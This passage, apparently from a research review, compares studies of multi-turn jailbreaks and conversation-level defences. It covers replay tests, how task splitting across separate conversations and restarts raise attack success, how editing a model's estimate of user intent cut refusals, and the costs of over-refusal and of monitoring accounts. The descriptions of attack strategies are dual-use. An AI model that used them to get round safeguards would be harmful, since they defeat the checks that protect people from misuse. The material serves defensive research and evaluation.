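| 5 | 0.51 (larger X-Teaming sample) | 0.51 |

The invented case reproduces the measurements closely, even though no message before the last one has any effect in it. It is probably not what happened, because it would leave 64% of the two-turn attacks and 33% of the five-turn attacks unrecovered, and the team would surely have mentioned so many failures. Still, a ratio of one half doesn't show that a model needs half of the conversation. The success rate of replays at each length, over many tries, would be more informative, and Wei and colleagues themselves suggest repeated replays to get more robust estimates.

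### What a short horizon means for a defender

If the last message of an attack also succeeds when sent alone, the target model failed on a single message, and better training on single messages could in principle prevent that. On these figures, such failures make up more than half of the two-turn successes. The other 46% and 36% needed both messages, so a test that sends one message at a time would miss them.

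The result also weakens the case for refusing harmless requests early. In the earlier example of a look-ahead defence, such a refusal was worthwhile only if it cut an attacker's chance of getting the harmful reply by more than 63 percentage points. In 54% of the two-turn X-Teaming successes, the second message worked without the first, so a refusal at turn one could have prevented at most 46% of them. This assumes that the attacker sends the same second message and that the refusal, which stays in the history, doesn't make the model more careful. If either assumption fails, an early refusal does more good.

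The first assumption is doubtful, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They stress that the removed turns may have helped the attacker find the later messages. Replays measure only how much the model's reply depends on the earlier turns.

These measurements also don't test how much of the conversation a judge needs to see. A message that draws a harmful reply by itself may still look innocent to a filter that reads only users' messages. And if the attack score rates one reply at a time, it doesn't capture harm spread over several. In the halved-document game, the request for the second half would score the same with or without the first request, so the game's horizon would be 1, even though the attacker needs both halves.

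The ratios come from two Llama models that are no longer current. Wei and colleagues also ran five-turn attacks on newer models, using 159 HarmBench goals and counting only the top score of 5 as a success. The ActorBreaker attack was previously called ActorAttack.

| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
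| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The last four models date from 2026. They resist these attacks better than the older two, but none resists them fully, and nobody has published horizons for them. The X-Teaming ratios come from the model in the table that X-Teaming broke most often. The few attacks that succeed against a stronger model might depend on more of the conversation history, or they might exploit a single message that the model's training missed.

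### A short training signal with the whole conversation in view

Wei and colleagues applied a related idea to TurnGate, the monitor that tries to block the reply that completes the harm. In TurnGate's original training, the signal for the decision to pass or block at turn $i$ is the sum of the rewards for that decision and all later ones. The team cut the sum off after $K$ further turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

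With $K=0$, training updates each decision using only its own reward. In a five-turn conversation, it would update the first decision using $r_1$ alone, while the original training uses all five rewards. The team trained eight versions from the same starting point, one for each $K$ from 0 to 6 and one with the full sum.

The F1 score used to compare the versions is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor does not block. The second is the monitor's score on harmful conversations, with full credit for blocking at the closure turn $t^*$ and partial credit of $\hat t/t^*$ for blocking at an earlier turn $\hat t$.

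At TurnGate's original blocking threshold of 0.5, longer windows generally gave better results. This advantage nearly disappeared when the team chose a threshold for each window length on separate validation data. F1 then ranged from 0.659 to 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

| Rewards used for each decision | Threshold | Harmless conversations left alone | Harmful ones blocked at the closure turn | Blocked too early | Missed | F1 |
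|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn only | 0.343 | 76.5% | 40.1% | 38.0% | 21.9% | 0.661 |
| Same turn and next two | 0.401 | 79.4% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 0.662 |
| All later turns | 0.463 | 78.0% | 40.1% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 0.664 |
| All later turns, original threshold | 0.500 | 81.8% | 37.7% | 31.8% | 30.6% | 0.644 |

Most of the original gap comes from the thresholds. The version trained on same-turn rewards gives lower scores overall, so a fixed cutoff of 0.5 is too high for it. The two versions are nearly equal on a measure that needs no threshold. The chance that a randomly chosen closure turn scores higher than a randomly chosen other turn was 81.0% with same-turn rewards and 80.9% with the full sum.

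Every version still read the whole conversation before each decision, so these results do not support judging messages in isolation. The experiment shortened only the stretch of later rewards used to train each decision, and did not test a monitor that sees less of the dialogue.

The result also provides little evidence about look-ahead defences. The same-turn reward already uses hindsight, because its penalty for blocking too early depends on where the closure turn falls, which labellers know only from the finished conversation. The training also used recorded dialogues, in which the attacker's next message is the same whatever the monitor does. Guo and colleagues' training method instead continues the conversation separately from two different replies. Future rewards might matter more there, because the reply can change what comes next.

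### Do longer conversations succeed more often?

Other researchers have compared short and long attacks directly, and their results suggest a larger role for the conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The scripts succeeded more often than single prompts for the same goals, and the gap widened with more turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points.

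The scripts had an advantage, though, because the team generated them with models it had repeatedly trained on successful attacks, and added a new script only if it succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges. The single prompts came from a different generator and did not go through this selection. Keeping only the successful single prompts would make them look more dangerous too.

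A smaller experiment by the same team gives a better idea of what extra turns add. They had the trained generators turn 50 new harmful requests into scripts.

| Target model | Original single request | Scripts of 2–6 turns | Scripts of 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

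The scripts of two to six turns beat the original requests by between 2.8 and 12.8 points. Longer scripts helped slightly on two models and hurt on the third, perhaps because the generators had trained mostly on shorter ones. The baseline is weak here as well, since 8% is four requests out of 50. It also consists of plain requests, so part of the gain may come from rewording them rather than from spreading them over a conversation.

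The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of turns. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the scripted attacks in the full collection as successes, while the team's other judge counted 26.6%. When people checked a sample of that model's replies, Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the ones they considered harmless.

To build *SafeDialBench*, one of the datasets used to test SpecGuard, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) had people try to steer one of three chat models towards unsafe replies in conversations of three to ten turns. They then tested 19 models on the resulting 4,053 dialogues and plotted safety scores by turn for one of the seven attack types. The scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth.

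The requests getting worse could also explain this trend. The people writing the dialogues were steering towards something unsafe, so a message at turn six usually asks for something worse than a message at turn two. Without a test of the same late message in an empty conversation, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from the history and how much from the message.

These tests also used recorded histories, so each model had to continue a conversation in which another model had written the earlier replies. Every model therefore gets the same test, but a cautious model can end up in a position it would never have reached. For example, a model that would have refused at turn two still has to reply at turn six, after a history in which it appears to have cooperated.

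Comparing whole dialogues of different lengths would also be misleading because Cao and colleagues give each dialogue the score of its worst turn. If every reply independently had a 5% chance of a failing score, 14% of three-turn dialogues and 40% of ten-turn dialogues would fail, even though the model was just as safe at the tenth turn as at the first.

### Turns, retries and search

A five-turn conversation can take many more than five exchanges to produce. After a refusal, an attacker can often go back, reword the message and try again, and the finished history contains only the attempts the attacker kept.

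Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of this search while capping the conversation at five turns. The generous setting allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the target and as many strategies and retries as its inventors intended. The restricted setting allowed 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts after a failure.

Across four target models, the restriction cut ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 points and X-Teaming's by 16 to 31. Crescendo's changed by −3 to +5 points. Since the turn limit was the same throughout, much of ActorBreaker's and X-Teaming's success comes from the number of paths they try. This fits the idea that many early exchanges help the attacker search for a path that works and don't contribute to the final reply.

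Much of that search can be repetition of one strategy with different wording each time. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming's message generator, which follows a new strategy on each run, with Crescendo's, which kept one strategy and varied only through random sampling. Both used the same rules for retrying. After 15 runs, the two had succeeded on a comparable share of goals, and Crescendo's had reached that share faster.

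That benchmark included no single-turn attack with the same number of exchanges, so the experiment separates turns from search but doesn't measure how much turns contribute. The small experiment in Li and colleagues' survey came closer. Gradual build-up clearly beat repeated direct requests, but the experiment allowed few retries.

Whether the information has to arrive in separate turns is another question. Wei and colleagues describe a 2025 method, called M2S, that condenses a multi-turn dialogue into a single jailbreak prompt. That prompt can keep the content of the early turns, so its success would not show that the early content was unnecessary.

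### A single-prompt detector in a dialogue

The studies so far concern what makes a model give in. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, measured instead how much history helps a detector. They used GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts. It pairs the prompt with the opening of a compliant answer and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The detector's score is the cosine similarity to a stored reference direction $\mathbf{g}$:

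$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(x),\ \mathbf{g}\big)$$

To apply this to a conversation, the team joined the last $W$ user messages at each turn, scored the joined text, and took the highest score over all turns. With $W=1$, the detector scores each message separately. When $W$ covers the whole conversation, it scores all the user's messages together. Its input never includes the model's replies.

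The harmful examples were 149 successful Crescendo attacks and the 537 human-written jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected in 2024. The harmless examples were 2,000 real conversations about as long as the human-written attacks. The table gives the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and attacks | One message | Three messages | Seven messages | All messages |
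|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks | **0.81** | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks | **0.50** | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, human-written attacks | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | **0.59** |

On the human-written attacks against Llama, the detector did best when it scored each message separately. At a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary conversations, it caught 50.8% of the attacks this way and 32.0% when it read all the messages together. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since every harmless message adds to the gradient and pulls it away from the unsafe direction. Padding an attack with harmless messages also lowers an average of turn scores.

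That explanation doesn't hold for Qwen, where reading everything worked best, though no setting was much better than guessing. On Crescendo attacks, the detector scored the attackers' messages as no more suspicious than ordinary conversations, and as less suspicious when it read more than one message. Those messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content appears in the replies, which the detector isn't given.

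The test therefore shows that simply joining messages together can make a single-prompt detector worse, but a judge designed to read conversations may still benefit from the history. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, by contrast, another internal signal generally separated harmful from harmless conversations less well without the history.

The choice of harmless examples changed the results even more than the window did. Against 183 artificial conversations about topics such as cooking and travel, the three-message version scored 0.98. The best threshold on that set flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations and 90.9% of the real ones.

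### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The results conflict less than they seem to because the studies make different comparisons. Wei and colleagues start from attacks that worked and remove messages. Song and colleagues start from goals and compare different prompts, after selecting the multi-turn ones for success. Longer conversations can succeed more often because they give an attacker more chances to find a good final message, even if the model would have responded to that message without most of the history. The replays and the removal test both suggest that a typical successful attack needs some of its history, but they don't show how much.

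A better experiment would separate the attacker's use of the history from the model's. It would test the same attacker on the same goals in four conditions, with the same number of messages to the target in each.

| | Model sees the earlier turns | Each message starts a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reads the replies | Ordinary multi-turn attack | Single-turn search with feedback |
| Attacker does not read them | Scripted conversation | Repeated attempts without feedback |

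The difference between the columns measures how the history affects the model, and the difference between the rows measures how much feedback helps the attacker. The experiment would need about 400 goals per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two rates near 50%. Many of these papers use the same 159 HarmBench goals, which gives a single rate a margin of error of about eight points either way.

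The researchers would then replay every successful attack many times at each length and report the replays that failed. They would need to score both the whole conversation and the last reply, or they would miss attacks that spread the harm over several replies. They should include current models among the targets, since older ones may have weaknesses that training has since removed.

Even a clear result would show only what the target model needs. To find out what a monitor needs, a defender could train the same one several times, giving it only the current exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. The test cases would include long harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. If accuracy stopped improving after two or three exchanges, a judge of the current reply that also saw the previous one or two exchanges would be enough. If accuracy kept improving, the defender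 would have a reason to track the whole conversation, even where the attacker's last message would succeed without the earlier ones.

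## What ordinary users pay, and what happens when the attacker starts again

An attack success rate covers only attempts at forbidden goals, and usually only within one conversation. It leaves out honest users whom the defence interrupts needlessly and attackers who open a new conversation after a refusal.

### How false alarms add up

False alarms add up in the same way as repeated jailbreak attempts. If the errors are independent, a check that wrongly stops 1% of an honest user's turns interrupts 18% of twenty-turn conversations and 39% of fifty-turn ones. To interrupt no more than 1% of twenty-turn conversations, it could wrongly stop only about 0.05% of turns, roughly the rate Anthropic reported for its probe-based system in real traffic.

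The harm to honest users also depends on what the defence does after a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per turn and twenty turns, a defence that blocks only the flagged reply blocks an average of 0.2 replies per honest conversation. A defence that refuses everything after its first alarm blocks about 2.

Errors are rarely independent, as the example of the crime novelist showed. Suppose nine users in ten never trigger the check and the tenth triggers it on 10% of turns. The average rate is still 1%, but the check now interrupts only 9% of twenty-turn conversations overall and 88% of those in the affected group. A test on a mixed set of harmless questions would show a 1% error rate whether the errors were independent or concentrated in one group.

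### Can a refused user recover?

Most tests of over-refusal stop after one reply, so they can't show whether the user could have cleared up the misunderstanding. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from 398 requests that sound harmful. They gave each request a harmless purpose, based on contexts that human annotators had validated. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media is taking a marketing course.

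A simulated user then follows a script of moves. Some moves explain the purpose, while others only object to the refusal, reword the request or fill time ("I see, okay"). This produced 5,970 conversations averaging four replies each, and the team used this design to test 14 models.

They scored helpfulness with a checklist for each request, which listed about 18 pieces of information that the honest user needs, after removing any that could help someone do harm. A conversation's score is the share of those items that appear in at least one reply. A judge model also graded each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a conversation counts as harmful if any reply scores 4 or higher.

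The table shows six of the models. The first four columns of figures give the share of the checklist covered, and the last gives the share of conversations with a harmful reply.

| Model | Request alone | Purpose stated in the same message | Purpose explained in later turns | Later turns without explanation | Harmful: request alone → purpose explained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
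| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Explaining helped on every model. All but DeepSeek V3.1 ended up covering more of the list than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that accumulated context works better than saying everything at once, but the model also gets about four replies to cover the list in a conversation, compared with one for a single message. A fair comparison would also let the user who explained at the start ask follow-up questions.

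The increase in harmful replies ranges from 4 to 56 percentage points. Some of it comes from length, because the score is that of the worst reply and a longer conversation has more replies. On Qwen3-Next, the average worst score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 when the user explained and to 3.3 when the user didn't, so three quarters of the rise didn't depend on the explanation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose by 0.6 with an explanation and 0.2 without.

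Compared with a model's average reply, the reply to a user who explained the purpose covered 16.4 points more of the list and scored 0.32 higher on harmfulness. Asking again with the purpose attached raised coverage slightly less (14.9 points) but raised harmfulness more than twice as much (0.84). Objecting, the most natural reaction to an unfair refusal, lowered coverage by 7.1 points and made the replies no safer. Replies to "I see, okay" covered even less. The paper attributes this to extra caution, but such a message also gives the model nothing to answer.

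Zheng and colleagues also conclude that a firm refusal at the first turn gives no lasting safety advantage, because conversations in which the user gave an explanation ended with similar harm scores however they began. This conclusion fits poorly with their own regression, in which the harmfulness of the first reply still predicted the harmfulness of the whole conversation.

### The model's estimate of its user

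A model can answer the same request differently after the user explains the reason for it, partly because the model forms a view of who is asking. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read and edit this view.

They showed a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, for instance whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. The probabilities it gave to the options served as its beliefs. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the model's internal activations into 128 numbers and writes those numbers into a second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. With $\mathbf{b}_a(c)$ for the first copy's beliefs about attribute $a$ after conversation $c$, and $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)$ for the second copy's, training minimises

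$$\mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbf{b}_a(c)\,\big\|\,\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The second copy can only match the first if the 128 numbers contain what the first copy inferred about the user.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the team used these numbers to place 390 prompts on a line from adversarial to benign. Position on the line predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.94, which means that a refused prompt looked more adversarial than an answered one 94% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the estimate causes refusals, because a more harmful request also makes its sender look more adversarial. So the team kept the requests fixed and edited only the estimate. Moving it towards benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker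 effect, and editing the model's estimate of the user's gender did no more than the random edits.

Refusal therefore depends on the inferred user as well as on the request, at least in this one small model. It is less certain exactly what the edit changed, because four attributes (intent, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and tone) lay along almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The model may hardly distinguish a hostile tone from a hostile purpose. If the same is true of other models, it could be one reason why objecting to a refusal backfires. Holmov and colleagues leave open how the model's estimate of the user changes over a long conversation.

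### Clearing suspicion

If a defence carries suspicion from one turn to the next, users need a way to reduce it, or every false alarm becomes permanent. THRD, the scoring defence, refuses everything after one refusal, so a user can't undo a mistaken refusal. A judge that rereads the transcript at every turn can reverse an earlier judgement.

How much an explanation should change the judge's estimate depends on how often attackers offer one compared with honest users. Suppose the judge puts the chance that the user is an attacker at 40%, and that after a refusal 60% of honest users explain themselves but only 30% of attackers do. An explanation then halves the odds that the user is an attacker, and the estimate falls to 25%. Once attackers learn to explain themselves as often as honest users, the estimate stays at 40% whether or not the user explains. An attacker can state any purpose that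 an honest user can state without proof, and the harmful replies in the benchmark came after explanations that anyone could copy.

A user's next request is harder to fake. A novelist needs to know how a poisoning looks to a detective, while a poisoner needs the dose. A defender can answer the novelist's question without settling who is asking. The benchmark's checklists contain only information of the kind the novelist needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 30 points more of them, against 4 points more in harmful conversations, so some recovery is possible with a small increase in the harmful ones.

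The prompt for TRACE, the defence that reasons through the whole conversation before answering, shows how hard this is to write as a rule. Miah and colleagues tell the judge not to treat a research purpose as a warning sign if it fits an ordinary harmless request, but they do list as a warning sign a user who takes the model's earlier refusals or concessions as leverage for the same harmful objective. A student who writes "you refused, but this is for a class" could fall under either rule. The judge must first decide whether the objective is harmful, which is what the student disputes, and TRACE's single-message tests don't measure how often it gets this wrong.

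Repeating the same refusal makes the problem worse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or gives up. A monitor that watches for escalation may then count the user's frustration as further evidence of an attack. The paper recommends that a refusal come with an acknowledgement and a next step.

One reliable way to clear suspicion remains, which is to open a new conversation, and it works equally well for attackers.

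### Starting again

The formula for repeated attempts applies to new conversations too. If a defence stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who starts ten new conversations has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. At the other extreme, the defence might fail every time on one goal in ten and never on the rest, so ten attempts would still succeed on only 10% of goals. A single attempt succeeds 10% of the time in both cases, so that rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by starting again.

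A restart also erases the evidence a conversation-level judge has accumulated. In the earlier belief-updating example, three flagged messages in a row raised the estimated chance of an attack to 39.3%, but the same messages sent in three separate conversations would never raise it above 3.9%. The attacker loses the conversation history too, but in the replay experiments more than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

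An attacker can do better still by splitting a task so that each part gets its own conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this with two harmful goals, one in phishing and one involving an incendiary device, which an expert had already divided into steps. They gave the steps to nine models in a single message, in successive turns of one conversation, or in a fresh conversation each. Across 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7% with a single message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the conversations were separate. On two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting made no meaningful difference.

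The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the judge was sometimes generous. A run counted as a success if it earned half the points on a checklist. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a phishing email or a login page, yet the judge gave it a point for a property of each in 21.7% of runs. With those two points, a run needed only two more of the eight to count as a success.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, used harder tasks. They kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models without safeguards usually get wrong. Their simulated attacker uses a weak model to split a question into harmless-looking parts, sends each part separately to a strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers.

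| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split over separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

The figures are shares of correct answers, which include some lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Splitting helped most on the models that refused most. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered many of the questions when asked directly, Crescendo did slightly better than splitting. A stricter model can lead an attacker to switch from long conversations to many short ones, which a judge that sees one conversation at a time can't connect.

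### Watching the account instead

The obvious response is to follow the user. Isak and Dressman's detector reads the model's replies in each conversation and records which items on a list of harmful capabilities they contain. The record $v_j$ for conversation $j$ is a row of zeros and ones, and the account's total is

$$V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_J$$

where $\vee$ gives 1 if either entry is 1. If one conversation yields the first half of the halved document and another yields the second, the records 10 and 01 combine to 11, and the account now has both halves. The detector raises an alarm when the total covers enough of what some attack requires.

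In a test on 336 cases, a judge that looked at each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, one that looked at the 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations caught 72.0%, and the capability record caught 75.0%. About 95% of the alarms were correct for each of the three. So most of the gain came from looking across conversations, and the method mattered much less, except when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, the 20-message judge caught 43% of attacks and the capability record caught 66%.

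Brown and colleagues keep a buffer of up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and show it to a classifier along with each new one. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for judging single prompts to 0.86 for judging users. With a smaller guard model they trained on these attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in many harmless queries still raised false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried.

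These numbers look worse for a real service, where attackers are rare. If half of Isak and Dressman's test cases were attacks, the capability record raised an alarm on about 3.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one attacker per 1,000 accounts, only about 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

Because entries in the account's record never expire, false alarms add up over months as well as turns. If an attack needs three capabilities, and each turns up by chance in 1% of an honest programmer's conversations, the programmer's record will contain all three with probability 25% after 100 conversations and 86% after 300. Letting old entries expire would reduce these false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

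Neither team measured the effect on users' privacy, but the designs imply different effects. The buffer stores a person's most suspicious prompts, which are likely to include the most sensitive things they have written. The capability record requires keeping much less text, but a model must read every conversation to fill it in, and the result is a file on what harm a person might be able to do.

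Both designs also assume that one person keeps one account. Isak and Dressman suggest tying activity to payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses, which are harder to change. This would also make anonymous use harder, and people who share a device or an address could inherit each other's records. Even if one company linked accounts perfectly, an attacker could still split a task among several providers. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each part to the model least likely to refuse it would succeed more often, but they didn't test this.

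### Defenders that forget

An attacker can also study the defence and start again with a new method. Training an attacker and a defender against each other is supposed to prepare the defender for this, but *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it goes wrong. The attacker settles on a few methods that work, and the defender, as it trains against those, loses its resistance to earlier ones.

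They measure forgetting between an early training step $t_0$ and a later step $t$ with

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$ and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the chance that attack $x$ works on the defender at step $t$. A positive value means that old attacks work better than they used to.

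This statistic can miss obvious forgetting. Suppose an attack worked 80% of the time at first, training cut that to 10%, and the rate rose back to 70% during later training. The defender has lost nearly all its improvement against this attack, but $F$ is $0.7-0.8=-0.1$, which counts as no forgetting. Comparing the current rate with the lowest earlier rate would give $0.7-0.1=0.6$.

The remedy is to keep training on old attacks. Each stored attack has a count of recent successes $s$ and failures $f$, and its estimated threat is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. A new entry starts with one success and no failures, which gives an estimate of 2/3. If the defender then withstands it twice, the estimate falls to 2/5, and the attack drops out of the pool. The counts shrink by 10% each round because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. The method draws a random plausible threat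 level for each attack and replays those with the highest draws. An attack with few trials has a wide range of plausible levels, so it is still replayed occasionally.

One training method extends MAGIC by rewarding the attacker for covering a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, to keep it from settling on a few kinds of attack. After 300 training steps, this attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on average against four models it had not trained on. MAGIC's original attacker had dropped to 14.3%, below an attacker with no training. A defender learns little from training against an attacker that weak.

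DACE's defenders also held up against attackers from earlier rounds, with no attack success rate above 1.88%. These tests don't show how much of that resistance a defender without replay would have lost.

None of this training involved a conversation. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded against the finished Qwen2.5 7B defender on 79.1% of goals, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC and 94.9% for the original model. Training on old single prompts gives only modest protection against a new kind of attack.

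### Who attacked the finished defence?

Most defences against jailbreaks no longer face strong adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Researchers who do use an automated attack tend to take an existing one without adapting it to the defence. Several of the results above have similar limits. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which studies how easily attackers can fool judge models, leaves to future work attackers who know the defence or adapt from turn to turn.

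A few evaluations do let the attacker search against the finished defence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* first tests its defenders on fixed adversarial prompts from HarmBench, then runs three automated attacks directly against them. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt after each failure, and GCG searches with access to the defender's internals.

| Defender | Fixed prompts | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Harmless prompts in adversarial style answered: before → after training |
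|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% → 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

Attacks that searched against the defender succeeded more often than the fixed prompts, up to five times as often. The last column shows the effect on ordinary users. After training, the Llama defender refused three in ten harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, but its compliance on the plainer questions of XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. XSTest alone would not have revealed these refusals.

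Rerunning the attacker's whole procedure is a stronger test. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents that use add-on skills and, as part of its evaluation, runs the original attack loop again against the final guard with the same budget. In the best of six risk categories, the guard cut attack success from 43.3% to 8.3%, and in the worst only from 53.3% to 43.3%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences, reports only results from an adversary who knows the defence, and names the one defence for which this test took too many resources.

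Human attackers are still the hardest to replace in testing. In the 2024 human study and Anthropic's bounty programmes, testers probed finished systems for hours or weeks. But neither measured how well those systems served honest users who returned after a false alarm.

### Tests that would settle both questions

A test of recovery needs pairs of conversations that match until the refusal, after which an honest user explains the purpose in one, and an attacker gives the same explanation in the other and then pursues the forbidden goal. The researchers would run each defence on both, at one fixed threshold, and report how much of the honest user's checklist it still covers and how often the attacker succeeds. Long conversations about medicine, security and crime fiction should make up much of the honest set, and the results should list interruptions per message, per conversation and per user.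 Measuring a 1% interruption rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 conversations. A provider could get these by running the monitor on real traffic without interrupting anyone and having people read a sample of what it would have stopped.

To test restarts, the researchers would fix the attacker's total number of messages and vary whether they can be sent in one conversation, in ten, or across ten accounts. The attacker should train against the finished defence, including its monitors, and then attack again after the defender has trained on newer attacks. If the success rate over ten conversations is near $1-(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the rate for one, each new conversation would be a fresh chance, and the defender would have to link conversations or make each attempt much less likely to succeed. If the rate stays near $p$, the same goals would be failing every time, and tracking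 the account would reduce users' privacy for little gain, unless the attacker can split the task across conversations.
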